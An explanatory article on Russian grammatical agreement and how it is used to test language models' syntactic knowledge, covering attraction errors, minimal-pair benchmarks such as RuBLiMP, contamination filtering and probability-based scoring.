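# Agreement as a test of what language models learn about syntax, with Russian as the main case

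## What is agreement, and how does Russian mark it?

Agreement is a grammatical relation in which the form of one word depends on a feature of another. English has a little of it, as in *the lamp is old* but *the lamps are old*, and *she works* but *they work*. Russian has far more. Verbs, adjectives, participles and many pronouns match a noun in number, gender, case or person, and a single noun can determine the endings of four or five other words in its sentence.

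Linguists studied agreement long before computers could write fluent text. Since about 2016, researchers have also used it to test language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because agreement depends on the noun in the right structural position, which is often not the nearest one. Russian suits this work because it has many endings that a model can get right or wrong. Understanding the tests requires some knowledge of how the models work and rather more of Russian grammar.

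### Language models and tokens

A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, usually by counting which strings of letters recur most in a large body of text, so tokens need not match grammatical units. The Russian form *lampami* 'with lamps' might be a single token in one model. Another might split it into *lamp* and *ami*, where *ami* happens to be the case ending, and a third into *lam* and *pami*, neither of which means anything.

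During training, the model processes a huge amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to give higher probability to the tokens that actually occur. Nobody has to supply grammar rules or mark which noun is the subject, so anything the model learns about agreement is a by-product of predicting text.

A left-to-right model estimates P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The GPT models and nearly all chat assistants work this way. After *The lamps in the corner*, such a model should give *are* a higher probability than *is* if it handles English agreement. A masked model, of which BERT is the best-known example, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. If the second word of *She works here* is hidden, the model can use both *She* and *here* to predict it.

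### Controllers, targets and government

*Agreement*, Corbett's survey of the phenomenon across many languages, uses "controller" for the element that sets the features and "target" for the element that must match it. In *Mary makes pancakes*, *Mary* is the controller, *makes* is the target, and number is one feature they share. The singular ending on *makes* indicates that there is one Mary, not how often she makes pancakes, which is why Corbett speaks of grammatical information that appears on the wrong word.

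Corbett's first Russian example is *Lampa stojala v uglu* 'The lamp was standing in the corner'. (In transliteration, *j* stands for the first sound of English *yes*, *y* for a vowel that English lacks, and an apostrophe for the soft sign, a letter that usually softens the consonant before it.) The controller is *lampa* 'lamp', a feminine singular (F.SG) noun. The target is *stojala* 'stood', also F.SG, and the agreement features are gender and number. Corbett uses the example against the idea that agreement is only a match in meaning, since nothing about a lamp is female. Meaning does decide agreement in some cases, as when British speakers say *the committee have agreed* or when a masculine Russian noun for a profession takes a feminine verb because the person is a woman. Slioussar and Antropova (2025) investigate the Russian pattern in *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role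 nouns*.

Government also links the forms of two words, but the governing word, unlike a controller in agreement, need not have the feature it requires. The English preposition *with* takes *him* and not *he*, though *with* itself has no case. The Russian preposition *o* 'about' puts its noun in the locative case, as in *o gorode* 'about the town'. Corbett shows both agreement and government in a line from recorded conversation, *Znaesh', kakoj mne vsegda davala sovet moja mama?* 'Do you know what advice my mother always gave me?' The verb *davala* 'gave' agrees with *mama* 'mother', and both are F.SG. The verb also governs *kakoj sovet* 'what advice' in the accusative and *mne* 'me' in the dative, though it is neither accusative nor dative itself. In the present tense, the verb would have a different agreement ending, but *sovet* and *mne* would keep their cases.

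Sometimes a predicate has no nominative noun to agree with. English then uses the third person singular, as in *That the lamps are old bothers nobody*, where the subject is a whole clause and the plural *lamps* has no effect on *bothers*. Russian uses the third-person singular neuter, which is called default agreement. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 45,000 pairs of Russian sentences for testing language models, distinguishes two settings for it. In the first, the subject is a clause, as in *Dalee neobkhodimo sdelat' obratnuju zamenu* 'Next it is necessary to make the reverse substitution', with neuter singular *neobkhodimo* 'necessary'. In the second, the sentence is negated and its subject is in the genitive, as in *Detej u Magnusa i Elizavety ne bylo* 'Magnus and Elizaveta had no children'. The verb *bylo* 'was' is neuter singular although *detej*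 'children' is genitive plural, and the plural *byli* would be a mistake.

People sometimes make a word agree with the wrong noun. In *The key to the cabinets is rusty*, for example, they may write *are* because the plural *cabinets* stands right before the verb. Linguists call this error agreement attraction. They call *cabinets* an attractor, which is a noun other than the controller whose features differ from the controller's. A Russian example from RuBLiMP is *Mestnost' vokrug sela sil'no zabolochena* 'The area around the village is very swampy'. The controller *mestnost'* 'area' is feminine, and so is *zabolochena* 'swampy'. The attractor *sela* 'village' is neuter, and matching it would give the ungrammatical *zabolocheno*.

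### Cases, genders and numbers

Russian nouns have two numbers and six main cases. Grammarians sometimes add minor cases for a few nouns; the ending of *v uglu* 'in the corner' belongs to one of them. Adjectives change along with their nouns, using a separate set of endings. Cherepovskaia, Reutova and Slioussar (2021), in *Becoming Native-Like for Good or Ill*, give the full set of forms for *novaja shkola* 'new school', a feminine noun with its adjective:

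| Case | Typical use | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (NOM) | subject | *novaja shkola* | *novye shkoly* |
| Genitive (GEN) | 'of' | *novoj shkoly* | *novykh shkol* |
| Dative (DAT) | recipient, 'to' | *novoj shkole* | *novym shkolam* |
| Accusative (ACC) | direct object | *novuju shkolu* | *novye shkoly* |
| Instrumental (INS) | means, 'with' | *novoj shkoloj* | *novymi shkolami* |
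| Locative (LOC) | after 'in', 'about' and some other prepositions | *novoj shkole* | *novykh shkolakh* |

Every Russian noun is masculine, feminine or neuter. In the nominative singular, most masculine nouns end in a consonant (*stol* 'table'), most feminine nouns in *-a* or *-ja* (*shkola* 'school'), and most neuter nouns in *-o* or *-e* (*okno* 'window'). But the ending doesn't always identify the gender. *Muzhchina* 'man' ends in *-a* but is masculine, and a soft sign ends both the masculine *den'* 'day' and the feminine *noch'* 'night'. In *Gender Agreement Attraction in Russian*, Slioussar and Malko (2016) conclude that in most cases a noun's form does not determine its gender. A human or machine learner has to infer it partly from the words that agree with the noun. In the counts Slioussar and Malko cite, about half of nouns are masculine, 30 to 35 per cent are feminine, and the rest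 are neuter.

Gender shows on targets only in the singular. The plural *novye* 'new' goes equally well with tables, schools and windows.

The form of the accusative also depends on animacy. For inanimate masculine nouns it is the same as the nominative, and for animate ones it is the same as the genitive. *Pol* 'floor' therefore keeps its form in *ja vizhu staryj pol* 'I see the old floor', while *kot* 'cat' changes in *ja vizhu starogo kota* 'I see the old cat', and the adjective changes with it. In the plural, the same rule applies to all three genders. Animacy does not affect the accusative of feminine singular nouns in *-a*, because they have a separate accusative ending, *-u*, as in *shkolu*.

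The table also shows syncretism, the use of one form for several grammatical values. English *sheep* is both singular and plural. Russian *shkoly* is genitive singular ('of the school'), nominative plural ('schools' as subject) and accusative plural ('schools' as object). The table's twelve cells contain only nine different noun forms and seven adjective forms, and *novoj* covers four cases. Reading the two words together resolves most of the ambiguity in each. For example, *novoj shkoly* can only be genitive singular, and *novye shkoly* can only be plural. Without an adjective, the reader has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

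Many Russian nouns have the same form in the genitive singular and the nominative plural. These include most feminine nouns, such as *stena* 'wall' (*steny*) and *dver'* 'door' (*dveri*), and many neuter ones. Masculine *stol* 'table' has two different forms, genitive singular *stola* and nominative plural *stoly*. Stress distinguishes some of the pairs in speech, as in *mésta* 'of the place' and *mestá* 'places', but ordinary Russian spelling doesn't mark stress, so the two forms are identical in the text a model learns from. This complicates agreement because a singular noun can look exactly like a plural subject. *The Role of Case Syncretism in Agreement Attraction* (Slioussar, Magomedova and Makarova 2022) gives the example *material dlja stat'i* 'material for the article', where *stat'i* is genitive singular but is spelled the same as the nominative plural 'articles'. Such look-alikes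 contribute to agreement errors in people.

### What verbs show

Russian verbs mark different features in different tenses. In the present they mark person and number, so the verb 'work' has six forms: *ja rabotaju* 'I work', *ty rabotaesh'* 'you (one person) work', *on* or *ona rabotaet* 'he' or 'she works', *my rabotaem* 'we work', *vy rabotaete* 'you (several people) work', *oni rabotajut* 'they work'. Future forms follow the same pattern.

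Russian past-tense verbs mark gender and number but not person. The past-tense forms of *rabotat'* 'to work' are *rabotal* (M.SG), *rabotala* (F.SG), *rabotalo* (N.SG) and *rabotali* (PL). The same form appears in *ja rabotala* 'I worked', said by a woman, and *ona rabotala* 'she worked'. In English, only *was* and *were* show agreement in the past tense.

A test of gender agreement on verbs therefore needs past-tense sentences, and a test of person agreement needs the present or future. Predicates can also be adjectives or participles, like *zabolochena* in the swamp example, which mark gender and number. Russian normally uses no word for 'is' in the present tense, so only the adjective or participle shows agreement with the subject.

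### Four kinds of agreement

Tests of language models in Russian cover four pairings of controller and target, and RuBLiMP has sentences for each. In the most familiar pairing, the predicate agrees with its subject in number, gender or person. For example, changing the verb in *Liturgicheskaja komissija rabotaet v Monreale* 'The liturgical commission works in Montreal' to *rabotaju*, the form for 'I', makes the sentence ungrammatical.

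Modifiers, including adjectives, participles and words such as 'this', match their noun in number, gender and case. For example, *v etom rajone* 'in this district' is correct, with both 'this' and 'district' in the locative, but *v etogo rajone* is not, because 'this' is genitive. Whether matching in case counts as agreement depends on the definition. Kibort, in *Typology of grammatical features*, follows Corbett in treating it as government, because the preposition assigns case to the whole phrase. Taktasheva and colleagues count it as agreement, as work on language models generally does. The distinction matters in practice because the preposition *o* 'about' is enough to determine the case of an adjective that follows it, but the adjective's gender can only be determined from the noun.

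The relative pronoun *kotoryj* 'which' matches its head noun, the noun that the relative clause describes, in number and gender but not in case. In *tekhnika, kotoruju on izobrel* 'the technique that he invented', *kotoruju* is feminine singular because *tekhnika* is. It is accusative because it is the object of *izobrel* 'invented', while *tekhnika* is nominative. RuBLiMP labels this match anaphor agreement, though relative-pronoun agreement is a plainer name.

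The last target is *sam* 'self', which adds emphasis, as in *Zhdali samogo bossa kompanii* 'They were waiting for the company boss himself'. It matches its noun phrase in number, gender and case, so neuter *samo* would be wrong with *bossa*. Linguists call *sam* a floating quantifier because it can stand apart from the noun phrase it agrees with.

All four can meet in one short sentence:

*Novaja lampa, kotoruju my kupili vchera, sama pogasla.*
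'The new lamp, which we bought yesterday, went out by itself.'

| Word | Gloss | Features | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *novaja* | new | F.SG.NOM | matches *lampa* in gender, number and case |
| *lampa* | lamp | F.SG.NOM | controller; nominative as subject |
| *kotoruju* | which | F.SG.ACC | gender and number from *lampa*; *kupili* governs the accusative |
| *my* | we | 1PL.NOM | controller of *kupili* |
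| *kupili* | bought | PL, past | matches *my* in number |
| *vchera* | yesterday | none | does not inflect |
| *sama* | self | F.SG.NOM | matches *lampa* in gender, number and case |
| *pogasla* | went out | F.SG, past | matches *lampa* in gender and number |

Four targets agree with *lampa*, the last of them six words after it. The nearer verb, *kupili*, agrees with *my*, the subject of its own clause. Replacing *lampa* with the masculine noun *fonar'* ("lantern") changes all four targets: *Novyj fonar', kotoryj my kupili vchera, sam pogas.* Making *lampa* plural also changes all four: *Novye lampy, kotorye my kupili vchera, sami pogasli.* The words *my kupili vchera* do not change in either version. Corbett treats this systematic covariance as the essential notion of agreement, since two words may share a feature by chance.

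Changing the role of "lamp" in the main clause shows that the pronoun gets its case separately. In *My podoshli k novoj lampe, kotoruju kupili vchera* 'We went up to the new lamp that we bought yesterday', the preposition *k* 'towards' puts *novoj lampe* in the dative, but *kotoruju* stays accusative because it is the object of *kupili* 'bought'.

Some Russian constructions have more than one correct form. In *Agreement variation in different grammar architectures*, Gerasimova discusses constructions in which several factors of varying strength influence which form a speaker chooses. A test that marks answers as right or wrong has to avoid such constructions.

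### Word order

An English speaker finds the subject mostly by position. *The dog saw the cat* and *The cat saw the dog* contain the same words but describe different events. A Russian speaker relies mostly on case. The usual order is subject, verb, object, but the main parts of a clause can appear in any order, as Levy, Fedorenko and Gibson (2013) point out in *The syntactic complexity of Russian relative clauses*. *Sobaka uvidela kota* and *Kota uvidela sobaka* both mean 'The dog saw the cat', with a difference in emphasis. In both sentences, *sobaka* 'dog' is nominative, *kota* 'cat' is accusative, and the feminine verb *uvidela* 'saw' agrees with *sobaka*. A rule that matched the verb to the noun before it would fail on the second sentence, and on the question about the mother's advice, where *mama* comes last.

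Case cannot identify the subject when both nouns have the same form in the nominative and accusative, a kind of syncretism. This is true of masculine *den'* 'day' and feminine *noch'* 'night'. In *Den' smenila noch'* 'Night replaced day', only the feminine ending of *smenila* 'replaced' identifies *noch'* as the subject. With masculine *smenil*, the same word order means 'Day replaced night'. In *Mat' ljubit doch'* 'The mother loves the daughter', the nouns also have the same gender and number, so agreement cannot identify the subject either, and a reader normally relies on word order.

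Flexible order also makes the task different for the two kinds of model. A left-to-right model that has processed *Den'* must assign a probability to *smenila* before the feminine noun appears, so it cannot copy that noun's gender. It can only use the verb's ending afterwards to raise the probability of a feminine noun that could serve as subject. A masked model predicting the hidden verb has *noch'* available from the start.

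## Why does agreement test for sentence structure?

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural because *keys* is plural. The subject is the whole phrase *the keys to the cabinet*, and *keys* is its head, the noun the rest of the phrase describes. *Cabinet* stands right before the verb, but it belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject and does not affect the verb. Choosing reliably between *is* and *are* therefore requires finding the head of the subject, which depends on how the words group into phrases.

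Any number of words can come between the head and the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives an example in which ten words, *on the far right that's quite old and run down*, separate *building* from its verb *is*. A program that predicts each word from the four before it can't use *building* to predict *is*. Raising the limit to forty words wouldn't solve the problem, because a writer can always add another phrase.

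Distance alone is a weak test, however, because a program could get the sentence about the building right by keeping track of the most recent noun, without recognizing phrases. That strategy fails when the sentence contains an attractor such as *cabinet*.

### Four rules for one verb

Suppose a learner has seen only sentences like *The key is old* and *The keys are old*. At least four rules fit these sentences equally well: the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, the first noun in the sentence, the majority of the nouns, or the head of the subject. The table applies each rule to some longer sentences.

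| Sentence | Nearest noun | First noun | Majority of nouns | Head of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The keys are …* | *are* | *are* | *are* | *are* |
| *The keys to the cabinet are …* | *is* (wrong) | *are* | tie | *are* |
| *The keys to the cabinet by the door are …* | *is* (wrong) | *are* | *is* (wrong) | *are* |
| *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | *smiles* | *smile* (wrong) | tie | *smiles* |
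| *By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades* | *trade* (wrong) | *trade* (wrong) | *trade* (wrong) | *trades* |

*The keys to the cabinet are*, the standard example in this research, rules out only the nearest-noun rule. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would pass. That model would fail on the sentence about the bankers, from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), but a model using the nearest-noun rule would pass. The odd sentence about the trader, from *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026), rules out all three false rules. That paper also points out that the subject is the most recent noun in most natural sentences, so these sentences cannot show a learner which rule is right.

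Other false rules, such as "match the most recent subject", are consistent with every example in the table. That rule fails on *The farmer that the parents love swims*, where *swims* agrees with *farmer* even though *parents*, the subject of *love*, is more recent. This sentence contains an object relative clause, which is a clause that describes a noun and has that noun as its object (the parents love the farmer).

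*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) notes that gender can separate the nearest-noun rule from the correct one as well as number can. This gives Russian an advantage as a test language. In the Russian sentence about the swampy area around the village, both nouns are singular but they differ in gender, so gender distinguishes the two rules where number cannot.

### Why a high score can mean little

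Linzen and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on modern networks. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers, in this case only 50. The network received each word as an indivisible unit, so it had no access to the *-s* on *keys* and had to learn from usage which nouns were plural.

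They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and trained the network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used a tenth of the sentences for training and tuning and kept the other 1.21 million for testing, because the sentences that matter most are rare. The network made errors on 0.83 per cent of the test sentences.

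The baseline makes that result less impressive. Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the common nouns alone, in their original order, so that *The keys to the cabinet* became *keys cabinet*. Without *to*, nothing marks *cabinet* as part of a smaller phrase. This network still got only 4.2 per cent of verbs wrong, so a list of nouns is enough to get most English verbs right.

A model could fail on every sentence with an attractor and still be right almost 95 per cent of the time, because attractors are uncommon. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in the same test set, 94.7 per cent of the sentences have no attractor between subject and verb, 4.3 per cent have one, and about 1 per cent have more.

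The results for the remaining 5 per cent are the informative ones. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones. The nearest-noun rule is always wrong on such sentences, and the network given only common nouns was wrong on 46.4 per cent of them. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6 per cent, while the noun-only networks did worse than chance, with error rates of up to 84 per cent. Distance alone had little effect, as performance hardly fell even at 15 words when no noun came between the subject and the verb.

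So the network had learned something about structure, though it relied heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9 per cent when a word such as *that* introduced the clause, and 25 per cent when no such word did, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*.

All of this came from a network whose training consisted of questions about verb number. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM simply to predict the next word, as developers train language models, and then checked whether it gave the correct verb form the higher probability, for example whether

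P(*are* | *The keys to the cabinet*) > P(*is* | *The keys to the cabinet*).

Its overall error rate was 6.78 per cent, eight times as high, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger Google model, with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), still got 28.5 per cent of sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. Later work overturned this conclusion, including *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018).

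### Building the hard sentences to order

Hard test sentences are scarce in Wikipedia, and the automatic parser needed to find them is most likely to make mistakes on exactly those sentences. Their words may also contain hints that have nothing to do with structure. Marvin and Linzen therefore wrote a template for each construction and filled it with every combination of words from short lists, which produced about 350,000 minimal pairs. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in one grammatical feature, and only one of them is grammatical. Besides subject-verb agreement, the set covers reflexive pronouns and words such as *ever* that need a negative context.

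For most constructions with two nouns, Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of singular and plural. This makes the scores easy to interpret. If the noun between subject and verb is an attractor in half the pairs and matches the subject in number in the other half, the nearest-noun rule must score exactly 50 per cent. The table compares that rule with the LSTM language model they trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, and with people they recruited online.

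| Construction | Example | Nearest-noun rule | LSTM (2018) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | *The author laughs* | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Inside a reported clause | *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The farmer near the parents smiles* | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | *The farmer that the parents love swims* | 50% | 50% | 85% |

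The 99 per cent shows that the network was not matching the first noun. The lower rows suggest that it was partly matching the nearest one, but that rule does not explain all the results for the four combinations of singular and plural nouns. Across an object relative clause (with *that*, and with people as the main subjects), the LSTM scored 83 per cent when both nouns were singular and 18 per cent when a plural subject had a singular noun after it. When both nouns were plural it scored only 50 per cent, though the nearest-noun rule would have been right every time. Marvin and Linzen attribute this to a general preference for singular verbs, as well as the influence of the nearer noun.

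Models can also move from one false rule to another as they learn. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked small left-to-right models through training. At first the models chose *is* over *are* almost everywhere, presumably because it is more frequent. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on plain plural subjects and fell on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. Accuracy improved in all conditions only after that. The average over all conditions rose slowly and smoothly, which concealed these reversals.

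### What follows from a pass

A correct answer is evidence against a rule only if that rule would have given the wrong answer. Passing on *The keys to the cabinet are old* excludes the rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, because that rule would give *is*. Passing on *The keys are old* does not exclude it, because *keys* is also the nearest noun. Even the longer sentence does not show that the model has anything like a grammarian's tree diagram, since a model that skipped any noun after a preposition would also pass. Researchers can only rule out more false rules, by adding constructions on which those rules fail.

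Meaning is a particular problem for agreement tests because a model can sometimes use it to find the subject without any syntax. In Linzen and colleagues' example *People from the capital often eat pizza*, only *people* could plausibly do the eating. Marvin and Linzen's sentence about farmers and parents avoids this problem because both can smile, so meaning doesn't reveal which is the subject.

What a pass shows also depends on how the network was trained, as Linzen and Baroni (2020) explain in their review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*. If a network was trained specifically on verb number, passing shows that a network of its design can learn agreement. Passing shows that ordinary text contains enough evidence to learn agreement only if the network was trained to predict words.

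The second result is more surprising, because the two rules seldom call for different verb forms in ordinary text. Experiments with artificial training sets show that a network can learn the wrong rule when its training data fits both. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained sequential networks only on sentences where the subject and the nearest noun called for the same verb form. On test sentences where the two called for different forms, the networks overwhelmingly followed the nearest noun.

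Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chat assistants, on equally ambiguous sentences, but varied how strongly each verb went with particular subjects. The models learned to follow the subject when the pairings were moderately predictable, even with subjects they had never seen with that verb. They did not when the pairings were close to random or nearly fixed. The proposed explanation is that *dog* occurs with *barks* far more often than *couch* does, so a learner given *the dog on the couch barks* can work out which noun the verb belongs to and then generalise. If that is right, word statistics can lead a learner to the structure, as well as being an alternative to it.

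### What follows from a failure

A model may find the subject but still give a wrong answer because it fails to identify the subject's number. For example, Linzen and colleagues' network made errors on *aircraft make*, where the noun has the same form in the singular and the plural.

A model may also choose the wrong form because it does not know the verb well enough. On the simplest pairs, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right 100 per cent of the time with *is* and *are* but only 60 per cent with *swims*. *The author swims* has only one noun, so the network cannot have matched the verb to the wrong one. *Swims* probably appeared too rarely in its training data for it to learn that the form is singular.

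Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, measured this effect with lists of about a thousand verbs. On sentences like the one about the bankers, one version of BERT, a masked model from 2018, scored 89 per cent with the few verbs in the original templates and 67 per cent on average over the long list. They describe a hypothetical model that, after *The keys to the cabinet*, correctly prefers *are* to *is* but wrongly prefers *exists* to *exist*. Whether such a model has learned agreement depends on the standard used, because it does not apply the rule to every verb but will still write mostly correct sentences if it seldom uses the verb *exist* there.

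Marvin and Linzen read such differences between words as a sign that a network's knowledge of syntax is not fully abstract. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, show that this inference is unreliable. They taught two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, a pair of invented nouns. Pictures showed one creature or several, and the captions were identical except for the noun, so only the pictures indicated which noun was plural. Training changed only the models' entries for the two new words. The models then chose the right verb form more often than chance with zero to three attractors. They did worse than with familiar nouns, so familiarity matters, but they could apply what they had already learned about agreement to nouns whose number they had learned only from pictures.

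A sentence's topic also affects its probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* than to *The moons emerge*. People seldom write about several moons, and this lowers the probability more than the agreement error does. This is a reason to keep the noun fixed and vary only the verb.

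Finally, the fault may lie in how the network was built or trained. Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the word-prediction experiment of 2016 with an LSTM of the same size and got 8.0 per cent errors on sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6 per cent in the original. A larger network made 3.0 per cent errors, so the training text had contained the necessary evidence. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did no better than chance on object relative clauses, but Newman and colleagues report that the largest version of GPT-2 scored 99 per cent on them with the original verbs.

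To show that structure is the problem, a test has to keep the subject and the verb the same and change only the noun between them. If a model predicts *are* after *the keys to the cabinets* but *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*, the number of the intervening noun caused the error. Missing vocabulary can't explain it, because the model matched the same subject with the correct verb in the first case.

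## How are Russian test sentences built and scored?

Marvin and Linzen filled templates with words from short lists, which gave them control over every sentence but little variety. Taktasheva and colleagues built RuBLiMP from Russian sentences that people had written. They kept each original as the grammatical half of a minimal pair and altered it to make the ungrammatical half. RuBLiMP has 45 sets of 1,000 pairs and about 86,500 different word forms. Nineteen of the sets test agreement, and the others test areas such as government, negation and tense.

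### From one sentence to two

The original sentences come from Wikipedia, Wikinews and Librusec, a collection of digitised books. An automatic parser labels each word's grammatical features and links the word to the one it depends on. One original contains the words *kosmonavt spal v nevesomosti* 'an astronaut slept while weightless', where the parser should identify *kosmonavt* 'astronaut' as the subject of *spal* 'slept'.

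Three members of the team, all computational linguists and native speakers, wrote rules that search the parsed sentences for a construction and change one word in it. To break number agreement in the sentence about the astronaut, a rule could replace *spal* (M.SG) with *spali* (PL). A program for Russian inflection supplies the new form, and the number of words stays the same. In the sets with attractors, the predicate takes the attractor's features, as it would in a human attraction error. In *Rasprostranennost' drugikh jazykov nevelika* 'The prevalence of other languages is low', the controller *rasprostranennost'* 'prevalence' and the predicate *nevelika* 'low' are both F.SG. The altered version has the plural *neveliki*, which matches the attractor *jazykov* 'languages'.

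Changing a word's form doesn't always produce an error. *Kosmonavt spala*, with a feminine verb, is acceptable if the astronaut is a woman. The rules therefore don't change the predicate's gender when the subject is a proper name or a noun for a job. Syncretism can also leave a changed sentence grammatical. If a rule changed *shkola* 'school' to the plural *shkoly*, a reader could also take the new form as a genitive singular, which would be grammatical in some sentences. So Taktasheva and colleagues discard changed nouns that look like another form of the same word. They check only the changed word, so an attractor like *stat'i*, which can be genitive singular or nominative plural, may still appear in the test.

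Other restrictions stop a single change from breaking two agreements at once. The rules never change a noun that controls several targets. They also skip relative pronouns that are the subject of their own clause, such as *kotoraja* in *lampa, kotoraja pogasla* 'the lamp that went out', which agrees with *lampa* but also controls *pogasla*. The parser does not link *sam* 'self' to a noun, so the rule searches the same clause for a subject or object with the same number, gender and case. If there is none, or more than one, it drops the sentence. These restrictions make a wrong answer easier to interpret but reduce coverage somewhat. For example, the sets for modifiers contain only nouns with a single modifier.

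Some of the published examples break more than one rule. One pair for number agreement starts from *Pua-Katiki – potukhshij shchitovidnyj vulkan* 'Pua-Katiki is an extinct shield volcano' and changes *vulkan* to the plural *vulkany*. The two adjectives stay singular, so they no longer agree with the noun, and a model could pick the correct sentence without comparing the predicate with its subject. A pair for person agreement replaces *ne bylo* 'there were not' with *ne budu* 'I will not be'. Past-tense verbs don't mark person, so changing the person meant changing the tense as well.

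### Removing sentences that models may know

Many language models are trained partly on Wikipedia. A model may assign a higher probability to a sentence from its training data than to an altered copy because it has memorized the wording, whatever it has learned about agreement. Taktasheva and colleagues tried to remove such sentences with MIN-K% PROB, a 2023 method that assumes a sentence from the training data is less likely to contain very improbable tokens.

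The method computes the log-probability of every token in the grammatical sentence and averages the lowest K per cent. If the average is above a threshold, it classifies the sentence as training data. RuBLiMP uses a K of 60, so for a ten-token sentence the average covers the six least probable tokens. Taktasheva and colleagues ran this calculation with 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. For each set, they looked for a threshold that left 1,000 pairs in which the grammatical sentence's average was below the threshold for every model.

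To measure the effect, they compared the filtered pairs with random samples of unfiltered ones. Accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower on the filtered pairs, averaged over the 25 models. The drop was 3.6 points for ruGPT-3.5-13B, the largest Russian-only model they tested, and 12 points for the worst-affected multilingual model. Two models scored slightly higher after filtering, but both were close to chance.

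The 6.9 points cannot be attributed to memory alone. The filter removes sentences with a high average, which a sentence can have because the model has seen it or because it consists of common words in a common order. Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may select for rare vocabulary and still miss some training sentences. The filter also uses only the grammatical half of each pair, and selecting pairs in which that half has a low probability will tend to lower accuracy even if no model has memorised anything. RuBLiMP scores therefore probably underestimate how often these models would choose correctly in ordinary Russian text.

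Newer models may have the opposite problem. The filter covered only 25 models, and the training data of later ones may include the original sentences or even the published pairs.

### Checking the pairs with people

Taktasheva and colleagues asked two groups to check a sample of 50 pairs from each set. The first group, 20 linguistics students, saw which sentence was meant to be grammatical and which feature was supposed to differ. They judged whether each pair isolated that feature, and accepted 94.35 per cent of the pairs.

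The second group, 144 native speakers working through a crowdsourcing site, provided the human baseline. They saw the two sentences in random order and chose the one without errors. They were right on 99.15 per cent of the pairs. The table gives the results of both checks for the agreement sets.

| What the changed word should match | Features tested | Sets | Pairs the students accepted | Pairs the crowd workers got right |
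|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate and nominative subject | number, gender, person | 3 | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| Negated predicate with genitive subject (default agreement) | number, gender, person | 3 | 86–92% | 98% |
| Predicate with a clause as subject (default agreement) | number, gender, person | 3 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Predicate and subject, with an attractor | number, gender | 2 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
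| Modifier and noun | number, gender, case | 3 | 91–100% | 98–100% |
| Relative pronoun and head noun | number, gender | 2 | 93–95% | 98% |
| *Sam* and noun phrase | number, gender, case | 3 | 96–98% | 98–100% |

The sets with genitive subjects look the least reliable, since the students rejected about one in seven pairs in the set for number. Crowd workers still got 98 per cent of that set right. The two results are compatible because the students also rejected pairs that contained two errors, and a sentence with two errors is easy to recognise as wrong. A model can score high on such pairs for the same reason.

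The human baseline is given to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. People judged 50 pairs per set, so one mistake lowers the score by two points, and nearly every figure in the last column represents either no mistakes or one. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 90 to nearly 100 per cent. Each model judged all 1,000 pairs. A model that scores 98.8 per cent on a set where people scored 98 therefore isn't necessarily better than they are.

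The baseline also combines several workers' votes on each pair, using a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Combining votes removes many individual mistakes, so 99.15 per cent is probably higher than a typical person would score alone.

### Three ways to score a sentence

Multiplying the probabilities that a left-to-right model assigns to the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. This is usually a tiny number, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence s with n tokens x₁ to xₙ, the log-probability is

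log P(s) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A sentence's log-probability is negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence. Most of this value depends on factors other than grammar, such as the topic and the words used. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, and the correlation weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. The topic and the shared words affect both sentences in a close pair in much the same way, so comparing the two log-probabilities mostly cancels out these effects.

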